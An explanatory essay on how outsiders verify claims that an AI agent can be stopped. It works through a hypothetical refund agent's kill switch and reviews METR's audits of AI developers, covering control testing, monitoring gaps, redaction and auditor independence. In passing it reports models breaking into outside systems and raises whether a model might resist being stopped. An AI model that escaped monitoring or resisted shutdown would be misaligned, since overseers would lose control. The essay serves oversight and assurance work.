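People who write a safety case usually want to show that their system is safe, so they may notice supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Bloomfield and Rushby regard complacency and this *confirmation bias* as the main hazards of assurance. They recommend defeaters, independent reviewers and counter-cases, in which someone argues for the opposite conclusion. A second team at the refund company could try to prove that the agent can pay out more than $20,000, and might well discover the slow fault. Bloomfield and Rushby don't measure how much bias these techniques remove.

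A safety case can also create false confidence. After a British Nimrod military aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, the official review described how safety cases can become paperwork that does little for safety. Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety". They also report an objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases would have bad effects on developers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way to gather evidence about risks throughout development, and that Greenblatt's criticism applies to cases written at the end. However, a company under pressure to release a product may still write its case at the end.

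Some arguments go unchecked because they are too long for anyone to read. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that assessors write a short statement of why the system is safe, where people may use it and under what conditions. Locherer and colleagues want cases in which an assessor can examine each claim separately and easily find weak points. Both proposals make checking easier, but neither ensures that someone outside the company does it.

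There is little evidence that assurance cases improve decisions. Habli and colleagues, who advocate them, acknowledge critics' complaint that robust evidence of their effectiveness is lacking, and say that industries adopt them because they seem sensible. Industries that became safer while using assurance cases also introduced better designs, training and inspections, so their improvement doesn't show that assurance cases work.

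The refund company could get better evidence from an experiment in which 20 reviewers receive the same test results. Ten would receive them as an assurance case and ten as an ordinary report. The results would include detection tests that cover only sudden faults, leaving slow ones untested. The assurance case format would have helped if many more reviewers in the first group noticed this gap, and done harm if more of them approved the release without noticing it.

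## How can an outsider check a claim that an AI system is controllable?

Suppose the refund company starts selling its agent to other retailers and claims in its brochure that the agent "has a tested kill switch". One retailer is about to connect the agent to its own bank account. The retailer took no part in the vendor's trials and hasn't seen the assurance case, so it hires a checker to find out how far it can rely on this claim.

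The sentence could be true and still not help the retailer, because an engineer who pressed the stop button once while the agent was idle would have tested a kill switch.

### Six steps

| Step | Access the checker needs | False claim it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obtain the exact claim | Written answers from the vendor | A stop that works only in a narrower sense than the buyer assumes |
| 2. Confirm that the tested configuration is the one in use | Version records and read access to the installed system | A result that belongs to an older or simpler product |
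| 3. Inspect the raw logs and failed runs | Records of every trial the vendor started, and the payment service's own record | A clean result that leaves out the failures |
| 4. Repeat a sample of the tests | The vendor's test installation for a few hours | Results that nobody can reproduce |
| 5. Add surprise tests | Freedom to choose states, faults and user accounts without notice | A control that passes only the tests its builders expected |
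| 6. Watch a live stop | The retailer's own installation and staff | A control that works at the vendor's office but not at the retailer's |

This order saves effort because the early steps need little access, and there is no point in repeating tests on a version the retailer will never use.

The checker asks the vendor for the exact claim, including the property, configuration, operating conditions, failure rate and time limit. A vendor might answer that its engineers issued 100 stop commands in March, with up to 200 open requests, and that the agent reached a safe state within ten seconds every time. That answer is specific enough to be useful, but 100 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3%. The checker also asks which result would make the vendor withdraw the claim. If the vendor can't name one, the checker has nothing to test in the remaining steps.

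Developers of the most capable models seldom make claims that outsiders can easily check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) partly meets this standard. Its section on misalignment numbers its main claims, so a critic can challenge each one separately. But several of the claims use words such as "low" or "somewhat unlikely", and it is hard to say which observation would refute them.

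To check the configuration, the checker computes digital fingerprints of the installed files and compares them with those in the March test record. They differ, and the retailer's version has two additional tools, one of which issues vouchers. The March trials therefore did not test whether a stop command also stops vouchers.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance systems in cars, defines an identification number for the software that matters to a vehicle's approval. A refund agent would need an identifier that also covers its instructions and permissions, because these affect its behaviour as much as its code does. If the agent's model runs on a supplier's computers, the checker can't fingerprint it and has to ask the supplier which snapshot the agent uses.

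The vendor's report covers 100 trials, but the raw log shows that its engineers started 112. They excluded 12 as equipment errors. The checker compares those 12 with the payment service's record and finds that nine were real equipment errors. In the other three, a payment went out after the stop. The true result is three failures in 103 trials, which raises the 95% upper limit on the failure rate from 3% to about 7%.

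The number of trials started matters even when nobody has excluded any. A control that fails once in 50 commands has a 13% chance of passing a batch of 100. If the vendor runs five batches and reports the best one, the chance of having a clean batch to report is:

*1 − (1 − 0.13)⁵ ≈ 0.5*

An outside checker should ask for all the logs, not just those the developer selects, because even an honest developer can overlook relevant ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems missed one of the four. The missed case came to light only when the company was assembling material to share with METR.

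The checker reruns 20 of the 100 reported successes, chosen at random. If the vendor's scoring software wrongly passed ten of the 100, the sample has about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. If the software wrongly passed only two, the chance falls to 36%. A small sample is therefore likely to expose a careless or invented report, but it can easily miss an occasional error.

Surprise tests are more likely to find faults than the vendor's own tests, because the vendor's engineers have probably fixed every fault that theirs revealed. The checker might cut the connection to the supervisor, stop one of two running copies, or issue the command from the night supervisor's account. Giving the retailer a sealed list of these tests beforehand lets the vendor confirm that the checker did not keep inventing tests until one failed. If the claim covers 200 open requests, a failure with 500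 would not refute it, though the retailer may want to know about the failure before its busiest week. Each surprise works only once, since the vendor can prepare for it next time.

In a live stop test, the retailer's own supervisor stops the agent during ordinary work, on a day the checker chooses and with a low limit on payments. The checker times the stop using the payment service's record, not the vendor's dashboard. One successful stop is almost no evidence of the failure rate, but the test can reveal faults that would occur every time, such as a supervisor who lacks the right permission or a firewall that blocks the command. It also tests the staff's response, since the ten-second limit is irrelevant if the supervisor has to phone the vendor to find the stop control.

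### Grades of evidence

A buyer who can't take all six steps still has to decide how much weight to give to what the vendor supplies.

| Kind of evidence | Example for the refund agent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | The sentence in the brochure | Whether any test took place |
| Policy document | A written rule that staff hold a stop drill every month | Whether anyone holds the drills, and what happens in them |
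| Developer's demonstration | The vendor's report of 100 stops | Excluded failures, easy conditions and later changes |
| Witnessed test | The checker watches stops that the vendor has prepared | The situations that the vendor avoided |
| Independent test | The checker chooses the trials and runs them | Rare failures, and routes to money that the checker doesn't know about |
| Operating record | A log of every real stop at existing customers | Situations that have not yet arisen, and emergencies in which nobody pressed the button |

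The grades are only a rough ranking, because evidence of any grade can come from the wrong configuration. A vendor's demonstration on the version the retailer will use may be better evidence than an independent test of last year's version.

An operating record is also hard to weigh as evidence. It covers real customers and staff, which no test fully reproduces, but it may contain very few of the events in question. If existing customers stopped the agent 12 times last year without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is still 22%. The vendor also usually keeps the record. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring before it restored limited access. This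 is valuable evidence that use can reveal what tests miss, but outsiders know of it because OpenAI chose to publish it, so they can't tell how many similar episodes other developers have not disclosed.

For most agent products, buyers can find little beyond assertions and policies. The 2025 AI Agent Index found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of its 30 products, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Some companies may show results only to customers, so these figures don't measure how much testing was done.

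### How vehicle approval combines evidence

Car regulators have long had to judge machines they did not build. In its *Assessment of ALKS against the Monitoring & Control Tests* (January 2021), the UK government asked whether a person could safely stop monitoring and controlling a car while its automated lane keeping system was on. Such a system keeps a car in its lane at up to 60 kilometres an hour, on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. For each criterion, the government named the relevant rules in the international regulation and the evidence that would show compliance.

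| Criterion | Evidence | What the evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The car obeys traffic rules | Audit of safety documents, manufacturer's declaration, real-world drive | British road signs, if the drive takes place in another country |
| It avoids collisions that a careful driver could avoid | Audit, track test of stopping behind an obstacle, real-world drive | Dangerous situations that do not occur during the drive |
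| It does not put itself where it would cause a collision | Audit, check of the signals to the driver, real-world drive | How a driver who has stopped paying attention will respond |
| It recognises when it is outside its intended conditions | Audit, real-world drive | Conditions that the drive never meets |

An audit can show that the manufacturer has a process for finding hazards and follows it, but the auditors mainly read what the manufacturer's engineers thought to write down. A declaration adds no new observations, but it makes a named company answerable if the statement is false.

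The drive can reveal a fault that nobody wrote down, but only if the situation that triggers it happens to occur. In the UK assessment, the drive counts as evidence about collisions only "insofar as situations may arise". If another car cuts in dangerously once in every 100 hours of driving, a two-hour drive has about a 2% chance of including one of these cut-ins. The regulation therefore also requires track tests, in which testers can stage a sudden cut-in or put an obstacle in the lane.

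The treatment of human control is especially relevant to the refund agent. A driver who turns the wheel with enough force must be able to override the system. The manufacturer has to justify the force threshold to the test service during the audit, but none of the five track tests that the assessment lists for control tests this override. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the system may begin stopping the car after ten seconds. The government recognised that a car stopped in its lane endangers the traffic behind it, so it proposed a legal duty on drivers to respond. The safety of the handover would then depend partly on drivers obeying the law, and neither a track test nor an audit can establish whether they will.

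UNECE later extended this approach to systems that assist drivers who must keep watching the road. UN Regulation 171 combines audits with tests on tracks and public roads, and adds monitoring by the manufacturer once the cars are in use. Its drafters expect the different methods to compensate for situations that nobody assessed directly. They also worded the requirements according to how an assessor can check them:

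- "Shall" marks a requirement that the system must always meet, including in every relevant test. The refund agent's payment limit belongs here.
- "Shall aim to" marks one that circumstances may sometimes prevent the system from meeting. The detection of fraud by a monitor is an example.
- "Shall be designed to" marks one that assessors can check more easily from the design than from performance. No test can try every possible route to a payment, so the absence of a route around the stop control fits this category.

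The methods compensate for each other only as far as they are independent. Under the lane-keeping rules, the authority chooses its track tests from the functions the manufacturer has described, and the audit examines the manufacturer's documents. If the manufacturer overlooked a hazard, the tests and the audit may both miss it. Someone checking the refund agent has the same problem if the vendor supplies the list of tools. The checker could reduce this risk by searching the installed system's permissions for ways to pay that are not on the list.

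A vehicle approval authority also has advantages that an outsider checking an AI agent lacks. The manufacturer submits a vehicle that represents the whole type, and the authority can refuse approval. An agent's vendor can change the agent every week, and in most cases no authority has to approve it first.

### How outsiders check AI developers now

Outside reviews at the largest AI developers have mostly examined the risks of the models and of their use inside the company, and do not test the kill switch of any particular product. But the reviewers face the same problems as the retailer's checker, and their experience shows how much a review depends on the terms of access.

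METR has carried out many of these reviews, on widely differing terms. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of the model's ability to do AI research. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview, but it could also run the model for ten business days. METR received no payment, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

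*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on even less material, using only Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it redacted nothing.

METR had the broadest access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. The assessment examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the question, reviewed internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The data covered unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try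 those models itself. By the grades above, this was an examination of the developer's records, not an independent test.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the released models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump. Access to the internal models' scores made that argument much harder to defend.

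### Disagreement and redaction

Access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote internally. According to Brinsa, the public version of the August report stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought a factor above two was plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

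An outside reviewer can do more than endorse a company's text, as METR's reviews of two Anthropic risk reports show. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but disagreed about the early warning, because METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for one. In May, METR (2026) had been more critical, arguing that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, that report drew on a staff survey whose small sample and coarse questions provided little evidence about overall risk.

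Readers can't check METR's own conclusions nearly as well. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the November assessment, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed these details because they could help other developers speed up. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it could not discuss. This is much better than silent removal because readers know where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's judgement in place of the evidence.

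Redaction on this scale is avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

Outsiders have examined safeguards as well as risk reports. In October 2026, METR reported that it had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents during three weeks of deep access. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the monitoring after the company extended its coverage.

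### Levels of assurance

The phrase "independently reviewed" can describe anything from reading one document to spending weeks inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) therefore proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels. The scale runs from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

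The levels differ more in whether the developer could deceive the reviewer than in how many documents the reviewer sees. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR still thought its methods at the time would not have held up against a developer that was trying to game the review. A higher level would require evidence that the company can't easily shape, such as logs the reviewer collects directly.

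If the vendor hands over records of 112 kill-switch trials, the checker can find the failures among them, but not a 113th trial that the vendor deleted. If that trial used a payment service run by another company, the service will still have traces of it. A label for the check should therefore state where the evidence came from as well as how much there was.

### What the European Commission can examine

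Everything Anthropic gives METR is voluntary, but the European Commission has been legally able to enforce the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether a provider complies, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can also require changes, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

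These powers cover little of the refund agent. The Commission could examine how the supplier's language model responds to attempts at fraud, but the payment limit, the queue and the stop control belong to a different company's system. The Act also gives the Commission a role in supervising a system when the same company provides both the system and the model it is built on, which could include an agent sold by the model's developer. National authorities generally supervise a system built by another company, and the strict duties on human oversight apply only if that system counts as high-risk. The retailer's checker may therefore be the only outsider who tests the stop control.

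### The case for and against access

Developers have a reasonable case for some secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so trusted evaluators should see it and publish their reasoned conclusions. The company said it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's.

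Cotra accepts that outside reviewers have a valuable role, but thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control. One group judging in private can't develop such methods, because other researchers need to see the evidence to find its flaws.

Whether a private audit is enough depends largely on how settled the test method is. An accountant can audit a company's books in private because other accountants would apply the same rules. A trial of an enforced stop is fairly similar, because two competent checkers would agree on whether a payment went out after the command. The retailer can therefore rely on one checker without publishing every log. Methods for testing a claim that a model would never resist being stopped are much less settled, so readers have more reason to ask for the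 underlying evidence.

Checking a claim that a system can be stopped also requires less confidential information. The vendor can publish the number of trials, the failures, the stopping times and the test conditions without revealing how its model works. Fraudsters could exploit the rules its monitor uses to detect fraud if the vendor published them, so the checker can inspect those rules privately and report only how often they worked.

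Security is a more practical objection, because every outsider with access becomes another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a METR key to public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally left exposed, but they failed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either incident. The refund vendor can limit the danger by having the checker work on a test copy at the vendor's premises, with permissions that expire when the check ends. A read-only view of the live system is enough for most of the remaining work.

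The time and money a check takes depend on what the buyer wants to learn. Demonstrating a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes about ten days of trials, but repeating 20 of those trials takes under two hours, and comparing version records may take less. Reviews of the largest developers cost far more. In the six months before August 2026, METR raised commitments of around $71 million for a programme that includes such reviews, research on AI capabilities and investigations of incidents. A small retailer could not pay for a similar review, but several retailers that use the same agent could share one check of the parts they have in common, although each would still need its own live stop.

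Independence is the hardest condition to satisfy. Anthropic states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, still considers the evaluator METR far too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and adds that it has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

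METR's published disagreements are evidence that these ties don't determine its conclusions. But although METR can report that a threshold was plausibly crossed, it has no authority to make Anthropic act on the report or release the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena the full material, which would legally require Anthropic to provide it whether or not the company consented. Critics of METR's independence would still have to find other reviewers with enough expertise to interpret the material.

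Anthropic's *Risk Report* includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment assessment. Such a review may catch errors in the argument, but an outsider should count it as part of the developer's evidence rather than as an independent check.

The retailer is in a stronger position than METR because it can choose and pay the checker itself, and can make the contract conditional on the right to repeat the six steps after every update. If the vendor refuses to let anyone see the 12 excluded trials, the retailer can decline to connect the system to its bank account.
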